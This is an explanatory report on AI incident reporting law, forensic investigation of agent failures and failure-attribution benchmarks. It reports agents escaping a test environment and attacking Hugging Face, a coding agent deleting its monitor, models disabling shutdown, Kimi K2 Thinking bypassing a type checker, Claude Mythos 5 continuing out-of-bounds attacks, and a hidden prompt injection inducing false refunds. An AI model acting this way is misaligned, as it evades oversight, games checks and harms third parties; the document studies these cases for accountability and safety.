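Read literally, the Act makes any infringement of a fundamental-rights law a serious incident, which could include a single unfair rejection by a recruitment tool. According to A&O Shearman, the draft guidance limits reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and gives discriminatory AI in recruitment as an example. Under the draft, a screening agent's systematic rejection of older applicants would be reportable, but its wrongful rejection of one applicant would not.

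The postponement did not affect general-purpose models. The Commission could enforce their providers' duties from 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), and it can fine a company for supplying incomplete information. The code of practice adds deadlines to the Act's vague "without undue delay", but its categories set no obvious deadline for reporting an agent that behaves in ways nobody intended without stealing or damaging anything.

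The code covers near misses but doesn't require developers to report them. Hennis points out that they appear three times in the code and nowhere in the Act. A developer must use information about near misses to identify risks. If near misses suggest that the risks have grown too large, it must also reassess its safety framework and update its report on the model. The developer therefore has a reason to record near misses, and a regulator could later ask for the records.

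*SB 53* also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which members of the public can report a critical safety incident. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state's public-records law does not apply to these reports, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Confidentiality should make companies franker, but it also means the public can't easily check whether anyone complies. In August, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone did.

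### What goes into a report

A report can alert an authority to something that needs investigating, or it can try to explain the event. Templates differ mainly because their designers had different purposes. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's template with the OECD's framework of 29 criteria and one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

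The Commission's template serves as an alert, with open-ended questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and it leaves the definite cause to the final report. It identifies the system by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. These details suit a medical scanner, but for an agent they could omit the system prompt, tools and permissions, any of which may matter more than the version number.

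Under both the OECD's framework and CSET's template, reports are meant to explain the incident from the start. A company using the OECD's framework would state whether the AI system directly caused the incident or contributed to it. The company could also choose from causes such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. CSET's proposal includes the technical documents that developers publish about their models and training data.

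The OECD's framework has two advantages for agents. It covers how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted, which the Commission's product numbers can't show. It also covers a wide range of victims, including businesses and trade unions, while the Commission's template concentrates on users. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke in, so a form about harmed users would have had no obvious place to record the main victim.

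A 29-part form is still a poor choice for the first two days. Companies rarely know the cause by then, and a fixed list of causes may push them to guess and later feel bound to defend the guess. The Commission's two-stage timing is better, and the OECD's questions would work well in the final report. Either way, some points need fixing. For example, the Commission's template includes an "end date" but doesn't define whether an incident ends when the company repairs the system or when the harm stops.

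The American laws need more content before the choice of template matters much. Arnold and Llerena list what a date and a brief summary would leave out about the Hugging Face break-in:

- how hard the test environment was to escape
- what instructions and incentives the agents had
- how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and warn those affected
- whether similar events had come before
- how OpenAI planned to restart testing safely.

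Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) agree in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure companies report enough information about serious incidents. They expect the state's current choices, including how it sorts incoming reports, to shape its handling of AI risk for years.

### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

Compulsory incident reporting is still new. In July 2025, only China and the EU required it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The case for requiring it is that developers know far more about their failures than governments do and have reasons not to disclose them. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures.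 Meta disclosed one later that summer, so its earlier silence did not prove that it had had no such failures.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California for a stronger law after the break-in. A company that discloses voluntarily has an interest in making its competitors disclose too.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee full reporting either. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and created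 a framework for disclosing misalignment. If the state's figure is right, few of those events would have met SB 53's definition, so OpenAI could have complied fully with the law without reporting most of them.

In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The hospitals had reporting systems, but staff often hadn't recognised the event as something they should report. This suggests that a vague definition can cause as much under-reporting as fear of punishment. SB 53's deception category could also lead to under-reporting, because an engineer would have to judge whether a model had "deceived" anyone before knowing that a report was due. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that a company may need an investigation to establish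 the facts that trigger a report, when the report is supposed to bring those facts to light.

Aviation has had more success collecting reports of near misses. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe their own mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because people choose what to report, the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, but they can reveal problems nobody knew about.

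Denmark's air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year until a 2001 law made reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free of punishment. They filed more than 900 in the following year. The rise shows that a legal duty to report and protection for the person reporting can work together, but not which change mattered most, because the law made several at once.

AI developers can copy only part of this. A pilot's report can be anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a report about 700 agents attacking another company would identify the company that filed it. Employees are a closer match for pilots than companies are. California already keeps certain employee reports out of its public records, and an engineer who sees a near miss may be more willing to describe it than the company's lawyers would be.

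### Near misses and the problem of overload

CSET researchers have argued for compulsory reporting of every incident, however minor, and of near misses. Minor incidents can add up to a serious problem that no single report would reveal, and reports of near misses let regulators learn about a danger before it hurts anyone. Arnold and Llerena remark that if companies report only deaths and billion-dollar losses, governments will learn little they don't already know.

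Authorities could manage reports of losses of control from frontier developers, but they would soon stop reading carefully if every business that uses agents had to report near misses. The EU unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models had 36 staff in August 2026, according to The Next Web. If ten frontier developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, the unit would receive 800 reports, or about 22 for each member of staff. If 10,000 businesses that use agents each reported one near miss a month, it would receive 120,000 reports a year, or about 15 for each member of staff per working day.

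The overload argument is therefore weak for frontier developers but strong for ordinary deployers. A mixed system could require frontier developers to report any loss of control, whether or not it caused harm, and let other businesses report near misses voluntarily. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena propose requiring immediate reports only for the most severe events. For other events, they would let a company send a short notice while it contains the problem and explain later, or cover many small events in one periodic report with pooled, anonymised details.

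They also warn against tying the duty to a company's own risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for those assessments. A company that had to report whatever its assessment found would have a reason to assess less carefully, or not at all. Near misses raise the same problem, since a company can avoid reporting them by not looking for them. A duty to report near misses would therefore need to include a minimum standard of monitoring.

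## Reconstructing the causes of a single incident

A company can report what went wrong long before it has investigated why. Suppose the refund agent opens links that customers send as proof of a delivery problem. On Saturday evening, someone posts a link to a fake courier notice on a bargain-hunters' forum. The notice contains text, invisible to human readers, telling any AI agent that the parcel is lost and that the shop has already approved a full refund. Security engineers call this a prompt injection. By six on Sunday morning, the agent has paid its 900 bad refunds. On Monday, an investigator who has never heard of the page starts work.

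### From evidence to hypotheses

The investigator preserves the evidence, builds a timeline, lists hypotheses, tests them, ranks the contributing factors and recommends changes, in that order. Preservation comes first because some of the evidence is already disappearing. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts a rule from computer forensics to rank an AI system's evidence by how fast it decays. The processor's working memory is lost first, often between one request and the next. The context window, the full text available to the model, is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. Logs, document stores and the agent's saved memory last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest.

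The evidence that lasts longest is often the most useful for explaining a failure, but usually the developer holds it and the victim can't get it. The shop can still save the evidence it has. The most urgent task is to copy every web page the agent opened, because whoever owns the fake notice can delete it at any time.

The timeline merges the agent's trace with the payment company's records, after correcting for differences between their clocks. It should list events without explaining them. Here it shows that the vendor changed the agent's prompt at 11 p.m. on Saturday, that the agent first opened the fake notice at midnight, and that the first bad refund followed two minutes later. Either the prompt change or the fake notice could have caused the refund, and timing alone isn't enough to tell which.

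Investigators should include ordinary explanations among their hypotheses. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want them to consider that a model working as designed did harm without any attacker, as well as attacks such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. Each hypothesis also needs a prediction that could prove false. For example, if the prompt change caused the refunds, customers who sent no link should have received refunds too.

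### Three inherited methods

Safety engineers have investigated accidents for much longer than anyone has built AI agents, and three of their methods are obvious candidates.

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through AND and OR gates. "The agent pays a refund that nobody is owed" might follow from a stolen credential OR false delivery data OR a prompt injection that the agent obeys. The injection branch requires a hostile page AND a scaffolding filter that misses it AND a model that obeys it. The tree shows which combinations are enough to cause the failure, and it can include probabilities. If the filter misses one hostile page in ten and the model obeys one in five, both safeguards fail on 2 per cent of hostile pages, provided they fail independently. A page written in convincing official language may defeat both, and this common-cause failure could raise the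 figure to as much as 10 per cent. Fault trees suit parts that either work or break, and are harder to apply to an agent in which every part did roughly what its maker intended. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Mylius that used language models to infer candidate causes from AI incident reports for a fault tree. This makes it faster to list hypotheses, but investigators still have to test them.

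The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which comes from aviation, sorts causes into four levels. Ezell and colleagues list these as unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Its strength is that it makes investigators look beyond the pilot. In the refund case, an investigator using it would go from the payment to the empty office at night, and then to the shop's decision to leave it empty. But its lower levels describe people, with categories such as fatigue and lapses of skill, and it has no natural place for training data or a faulty filter. Putting a factor in a category also doesn't show that the factor caused anything.

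Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) because she thought accidents should not be modeled as chains of failures. CAST treats an accident as a loss of control. The investigator diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, then works out why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. The shop's manager controls the agent through limits and permissions and gets a sales report each morning, so nobody had any feedback for six hours, even though no component had broken. CAST fits agents best of the three methods, but it gives no probabilities and needs honest interviews at several companies. It also requires finding out what each controller believed, which is hard when one of them is a language model.

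### Factors in the agent and around it

Ezell and colleagues built their framework for agents on this human-factors tradition, and it sorts causes into three kinds. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to each use and cover the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are breakdowns in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They are the causes closest to the harm, and they arise from the other two kinds.

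| Kind of factor | In the refund case | Evidence that would test it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | The filter passed the page's hidden text to the model as if it were ordinary evidence | Logs of what the filter received and passed on | The vendor |
| System: training | The model had not learned to distrust instructions found in web pages | The developer's training records; tests on other hostile pages | The model developer |
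| Contextual: information | A page with hidden instructions was in circulation | An archived copy of the page | The site hosting it; the shop, by blocking it |
| Contextual: tools | The agent could open any link a customer sent | Its permissions that night | The shop |
| Cognitive: understanding | The agent treated the page's claim of approval as the shop's own | The reasoning text, then replays | The developer and the vendor |

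The last column is the framework's main practical benefit, since one failure gives several parties something to fix. The boundaries between categories are loose, and Ezell and colleagues accept that some factors belong in two. They also stress that "cognitive error" describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person. An entry such as "failure of understanding" is therefore a hypothesis, and it explains little until someone has tested it.

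The three categories explain little about why the shop had nobody on duty or why the vendor shipped that filter. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, looked for causes of this kind in the public reports on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Macrae's 2022 article in *Risk Analysis* identified five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. In the refund case, the structural source might be that four companies each controlled one part of the system. The unstaffed night would be an organisational source, and the weak filter a technological one. The epistemic source would be that nobody knew how the agent treated hostile pages, perhaps because the vendor had tested only friendly ones. If clerks had complained about odd refunds for weeks and the manager had dismissed the complaints as early glitches,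 that would be a cultural source. Macrae derived the scheme from a single accident, so an investigator should use it as a list of possible causes to check.

### Replaying the failure

The page is the main suspected cause, but the trace shows only that the agent read it and then paid. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to the common practice of having a person or a model read a finished transcript and name the cause, because a reader can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the agent to its state just before the failure, change only the suspected factor, and let it continue running.

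*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers open-source software for reconstructing the causes of an incident. Its example is a support agent that is tricked into paying a refund by a hidden instruction. Because the model picks its words partly at random, one rerun proves little, so Shah runs each version of the incident many times and compares how often each ends badly. The agent's tools must be replaced with dummies that return recorded answers, because otherwise the reruns would issue more refunds.

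The model's randomness is one reason reruns differ. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, names two more: the memory and files that the scaffolding assembles into the model's input change slightly between runs, and outside services give different replies. Configuration files and folder layouts were the same in every run, while reasoning, choice of tools and the agent's own notes varied.

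Suppose the investigator replays one of the 900 conversations 20 times with the fake notice and 20 times with a genuine courier notice in its place. The agent pays the bad refund in 14 of the replays with the fake notice and in 1 of the replays with the genuine one.

### The probability that the page was necessary

These rates can answer a question about the real event: given that the agent read the page and paid, how likely is it that it would not have paid without the page? *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this the probability of necessity (PN):

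PN = P(no failure had the page been absent | page present, failure occurred).

Nobody can observe this directly, because the same run can't happen both with and without the page. The two failure rates still set a minimum:

PN ≥ (0.70 − 0.05) / 0.70 ≈ 0.93.

About 70 of 100 runs with the page fail, compared with about 5 of 100 without it. Even if 5 of the 70 failures would have happened without the page, the other 65 would not have. The probability that the page was necessary for a given failure is therefore between about 0.93 (65/70) and 1. According to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), this lower bound is the tightest that a randomised experiment can give, so more replays of the same kind would make the two failure rates more precise but would not remove the remaining uncertainty. The same bound implies that a factor that at least doubles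 the failure rate was more likely than not necessary.

Twenty replays is a small sample. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the failure rate is 48 to 85 per cent with the page and 1 to 24 per cent without it. If the true rates are at the unfavourable ends of these intervals, 48 and 24 per cent, the minimum falls to about 51 per cent. With 200 replays of each kind and the same proportions, the same calculation would give about 86 per cent. An investigator who reports "93 per cent" should therefore also give the number of replays.

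The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The replays resemble the real case. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), which discusses whether a treatment caused one patient's reaction, notes that the bound needs data on people comparable to that patient. Here, replaying one conversation tests one refund. To speak about all 900, the investigator should replay a random sample of them.
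- Swapping the page changed nothing else. Deleting it without a substitute would also have left the agent with no evidence of a delivery problem, which might by itself have stopped the refund.
- The agent really read the page that night. If gaps in the log leave only an 80 per cent chance of this, the investigator has to multiply, and 0.93 becomes 0.74.

The page can have a high probability of necessity without being the only cause. If a better filter would have prevented the same refund, the filter's weakness was also necessary.

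### When a replay is not a replay

A restored agent can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a benchmark whose simulated tools failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a model so that nothing else could vary. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they departed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshot had not recorded how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. When that position was saved too, every copy matched the original run.

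An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have trusted them. Checking final results would not have helped either, since these matched throughout. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every claim based on replay to include a measured rate of agreement with the original run, and they found no existing method that reported one. Exact agreement may be impossible with a model that runs on its developer's servers, but the shop can still compare failure rates. Replays that fail 70 per cent of the time look sound if 70 per cent of Sunday's conversations containing the link ended in a refund, but they are missing something if 98 per cent did.

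Causes are hardest to establish when the model has changed since the incident. Suppose the developer updates it on Monday morning, and replays on the new version fail twice in 20 with the page and once in 20 without. The formula now gives 0.5, but that number describes the new model, so it can't rule out the page as the cause of Sunday's failure. A high failure rate with the page on the new version would be some indirect evidence that the page was the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it. Without this, outsiders often can't know which model they are testing.

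In one hypothetical case, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer has the weights and training data and can trace the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm using the assistant has logs and reaches medium confidence about the cause. The regulator sees only the outputs of a model that has since changed, and can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what it read. The shop in the refund case is in the same position as the firm, so its report should avoid claims about training that only the developer could check.

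### Confusion or intent

The refund agent probably mistook the hidden text for the shop's approval. For some failures, however, investigators need to know whether the model knew its users would forbid what it was doing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers in a new field called model forensics, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes the program monitoring it. If the agent was confused, a simple rule that blocks deletions without approval may be enough to prevent a repeat, but an agent that deleted the program deliberately may find a way around the rule. The post uses "mistake" for harm that a system causes without realising it, and reserves "misalignment" for cases where the system knowingly violated the user's intent.

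Alarming behaviour often has a harmless explanation. The post reviews ten cases, including one in which models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism meant to shut them down. The behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared once the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

The accompanying paper, *Model Incrimination*, sets out a two-step method and tries it in six test environments. Researchers read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. In one environment, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, had to add a type checker (a program that looks for a certain kind of coding error) to some software and commit a file. Errors already in the code blocked the commit. In 13 per cent of runs, the model went against its instructions and bypassed the checker instead of fixing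 the errors. Its reasoning sometimes included complaints about the work involved.

The model cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It never said that another programmer in the same position needn't fix the errors, which it should sometimes have said if it had misunderstood the task. To look for signs that it knew it was doing wrong, the researchers let it choose how closely a reviewer would examine its work. It was no more likely to choose the narrow review after cheating. The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding effort but found no substantial evidence that it knew its user would object. They acknowledge that the second finding is weak, because a model that recognised the test or didn't understand it would have produced the same result.

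Aditya and Gerson show how easy it is to misjudge a model's motive. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files revealed that its main client used its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to investors in 65 per cent of runs, and made no disclosure when the files contained only routine material. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35 per cent, and removing several motives together lowered it to about 3 per cent. Ethics therefore mattered most, although the model cited another reason more often. Disclosure also depended on the recipient: the model told the company's board in 88 per cent of runs, but its landlords in 11 per cent.

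Some factors had a detectable effect only in combination with other changes. For example, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until the researchers had removed several stronger motives. An investigator who tests one factor at a time can therefore wrongly rule out a factor. To address this, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) varies twelve factors across many combinations and estimates the effect of each statistically. Six of the factors are conditions that should matter if a model is pursuing aims such as self-preservation.

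Anthropic used similar methods in 2026 on real incidents in which its models attacked outside systems during hacking exercises mistakenly connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first reported that the model seemed to believe this. Replays cast doubt on that. At one decision point, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, rising to about 88 per cent when it was given stronger evidence. It continued its out-of-bounds actions in about 45 per cent of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from pursuing its original plan. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own words.

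In another of the incidents, an internal research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so an outcome that would look reassuring in a trace may have been luck. The replays also had limits, because another model simulated the tools' replies in the longer ones, and the transcript still contained the earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more.

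Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. This behavior falls somewhere between a mistake and a knowing violation, which suggests that those two categories are too coarse for some of the most important cases.

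### Ranking the factors and choosing changes

Investigators can use replays to rank contributing factors by effect. Suppose the investigator also tests scaffolding that marks all web text as untrusted, and the agent pays the bad refund in 4 of 20 replays.

| What changes | Bad refunds in 20 replays | Likely loss that night |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | £36,000 |
| The fake page is absent | 1 | about £2,600 |
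| The scaffolding marks web text as untrusted | 4 | about £10,300 |
| The shop caps refunds at 20 an hour | 14 | at most £7,200 |

The missing cap had no effect on the failure rate, but it contributed more to the financial loss than the scaffolding did. Removing the page reduces both failures and losses the most, but the next attacker will use a different page, while the cap will still limit losses. The shop should install the cap first, ask the vendor to change the scaffolding, and block the page because that takes only a minute.

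Measuring the effect of each step separately doesn't show its share of the blame. Shah built an artificial failure that required two bad steps together, and single-step tests assigned those steps more than 100% of the blame in total. The Shapley value, which averages each step's effect over the possible combinations of the other steps, was 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The incident here likewise required both the page and the weak filter. Finding such steps automatically in a long run is a separate research problem, covered in the next section.

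### Is there a root cause?

Leveson and other safety researchers object that a "root cause" is just the point where the investigator stopped asking why. The agent paid because of the page, and the page worked because the filter didn't stop it. The vendor shipped that filter because customers wanted a cheap product, and the shop bought the product because its margins were thin. The chain has no natural stopping point, so investigators tend to stop at a cause that is familiar, that they can fix, or that lies with another company.

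The objection is right, and it matters in practice because rules still require root causes. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models required a root cause analysis after a serious incident, but Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to conduct one. A company could satisfy such a rule by naming the cause least damaging to its reputation.

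An investigator still has to stop somewhere, and can do so openly by following each branch until it reaches a change that a named party could make, then recording why the branch ends there. The shop, for example, can set a cap but can't alter the economics of online retail. Investigators can also find a useful fix without identifying a single cause. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the behaviour in a separate test.

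If an incident report names no root cause and gives many contributing factors equal weight, each company involved can blame the factors other than its own. For each factor, the report should therefore give its measured or estimated effect, the party that can change it, and a replay or test that would show whether the change worked.

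## Finding the faulty step when several agents work together

Replaying a failed run works well once an investigator suspects a particular step. But when several agents share a job, the trace may contain hundreds of steps, and replaying each one dozens of times takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore tried to build programs that analyze the trace and identify which agent and which step caused the failure. They call this task failure attribution, though it covers only the technical cause.

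### The decisive error

Zhang et al. (2025) set out the task of identifying the agent and step that caused a failure, and built a benchmark for it called Who&When. They define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the responsible agent as the one that took that step.

Suppose a school uses three agents to hire coaches for a trip. There are 160 pupils and each coach seats 50, so the school needs four. The agents book three, and ten pupils have no seat.

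| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step save the trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records | Opens the list of pupils | There is nothing to correct |
| 2 | Records | Reports 106 pupils instead of 160 | Yes, the planning agent would then ask for four coaches |
| 3 | Planning | Divides 106 by 50 and asks for three coaches | Yes, if it asks for four |
| 4 | Booking | Books three coaches | Yes, if it books four |

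Step 2 is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the trip, so the records agent is responsible. The other two agents acted sensibly on the number they received.

*ReCast* (2026), which proposes a later attribution method, puts the rule formally. Let Z be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. For each step t, keep everything before t, replace the action at t with a feasible correct one, and let the agents carry on from there. If τ̃ₜ is the resulting run, the decisive step is

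t* = min{t : Z(τ̃ₜ) = 1}.

### The first benchmark

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team. The other 58 runs, which are generally longer, came from a system designed by people. Experts read each log and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, but were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. They did not rerun the agents, so each label is an expert's opinion about what correcting that step would have done.

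The study tried three ways of having a language model search a log:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the start, judges after each step whether the decisive error has happened, and stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model picks the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, until one step is left.

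The last two methods are unreliable on long logs. A model that raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of steps has only a 14 per cent chance of reaching an error at step 100 without raising one first. Repeatedly halving a 256-step log until one step is left takes eight choices, and a model that makes each choice correctly 80 per cent of the time gets all eight right only 17 per cent of the time.

The best average accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the faulty agent, achieved by reading the whole log at once, and 14.2 per cent for naming the faulty step, achieved by going through the log step by step. On the longest logs, accuracy was close to zero.

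### What raised the scores

Fuller logs made the faulty step much easier to find. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that these gaps make at least 21 per cent of the benchmark's failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete traces and a runnable copy of each system. Their attribution agent found the right step in 17 per cent of cases from the outputs alone and in 30 per cent from the full trace. Letting it also rerun the system from suspected steps raised its accuracy only to 33 per cent, so on this benchmark the fuller logs helped more than the replays.

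Other gains came from organising the log before searching it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a method that identifies which earlier steps each step depended on and traces errors back along those links. It names the right agent in about 77 per cent of the Who&When runs. Another method, FAMAS, looks for actions that are more common in failed runs of a task than in successful ones, without using a language model as the judge. According to *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), FAMAS finds the right step in 41.4 per cent of the 58 longer runs and 23.8 per cent of the others.

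A third approach is to train a model for the task. This takes thousands of labelled failures, far more than experts can read. *AgenTracer* produced them by replaying failed runs with corrections and by planting errors. It used them to train a small model that beat much larger general ones by up to 18 per cent on Who&When. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some point, then injects a single failure. This has produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known.

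However, planted errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested two trained classifiers on a different collection that contains both kinds, and each classifier was about 46 percentage points more accurate on the planted errors. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool will do after a real incident.

### Long runs

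Runs average 22 steps in Who&When and fewer than eight in Who&When Pro. Real traces can be far longer, and *SAFARI* reports that some no longer fit into even the largest context windows. It therefore gives the model tools to search the trace instead of loading all of it.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best test on long runs. It contains 1,140 natural failures averaging 156 steps, in which the median error came 48 steps before the end. Five existing methods, all using the same model, found the faulty step in 30 to 36 per cent of the Who&When runs but in only 3 to 13 per cent of the LongRCA Bench runs. The tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole drop. A new method reached 24.1 per cent. It first retrieves suspicious passages, then checks whether an agent made the error itself or inherited it from its instructions.

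| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | Best averages in the original study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, the 58 longer runs | *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, the other 126 | *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| 220 runs with full traces | Chen and colleagues, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 1,140 long runs | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

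Stronger models help somewhat. In a sample of 200 of the long failed runs, weighted equally across five sources, the new method identified the faulty step 27 per cent of the time with the cheap model used for the main test and 31.5 per cent of the time with Kimi K3. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models and likewise found that errors in locating the fault were largest on the longest runs.

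### Whether the labels mark causes

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and a program can sometimes match the labels without reading the runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step matched the label 67 to 96 per cent of the time on some sets of runs. In their own collection of customer-service failures, the agent had usually given up, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. When they checked by replay, only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that put the goal out of reach, and always naming the last step did little better than chance on those 66. They want every attribution score reported as a gain over the best such rule, which seems a sensible minimum.

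Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested the labels more directly, although on coding agents working alone. They restarted an agent from many points in its own failed run to estimate V(hₜ), its chance of success given everything up to step t. The damage done by step t is then

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

In one run, a routine file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and the number of successful restarts fell from 9 out of 32 to none.

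They did this for 47 failed runs, at an average of 331 restarts each, and had four OpenAI models read the same runs and name the first mistake. At 66 per cent of the steps the models named, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all. The models picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. The two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, also named a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator did only a little better, with no drop at five of the ten labelled steps tested.

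The models often picked an edit that put the wrong idea into the code, but the agent had usually adopted the idea earlier, while it was still reading. The restarts can't reliably identify a single step either. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and when Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their whole procedure, it picked the same step only 28 per cent of the time. They could more reliably identify a point after which the agent almost never recovered.

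### What goes wrong in agent teams

The kinds of failure found in agent teams help explain why a single faulty step is hard to identify. Cemri, Pan and co-authors (2025) developed MAST, a classification of 14 types of failure in three groups, and applied it to 1,642 traces.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps; not recognising when the task is finished; disobeying the task's requirements |
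| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning; drifting off the task; not asking for clarification |
| Checking the work | 24% | Checking wrongly; checking too little or not at all; stopping too soon |

Annotators applied the scheme consistently, with an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They evidently agree more easily on the kind of failure than on where it happened. Many of these failures have no obvious location. For example, no single repetition is the error when a team of agents repeats the same search thirty times.

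The percentages are less dependable than the categories. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o, and earlier versions of the paper gave different shares. Such shares can also reflect how researchers chose their tasks. In one set of agent-safety tests that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks arrived through replies from online services, but 84.6 per cent of the classified test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such replies are a particular weak point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that MAST's checking failures are common in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure.

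MAST's traces come from teams that share one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different parties and keep their own private records. Some MAST failure types, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise in the same form among these agents. New types also appear, such as an agent never discovering that another could have done the job.

### When no single step is to blame

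A single run commonly contains several errors. According to *CatchBench* (2026), TRAIL, a collection of 148 annotated traces, contains 841 errors, an average of nearly six per trace. The definition of a decisive error works poorly for some combinations of errors.

Suppose the booking agent also misread the date and hired the coaches for the wrong day. Correcting only the number of pupils gets the school four coaches on the wrong day, and correcting only the date gets it three on the right day. Neither correction alone saves the trip, so neither error is decisive under the definition, but an annotator who has to fill in a form will still name one.

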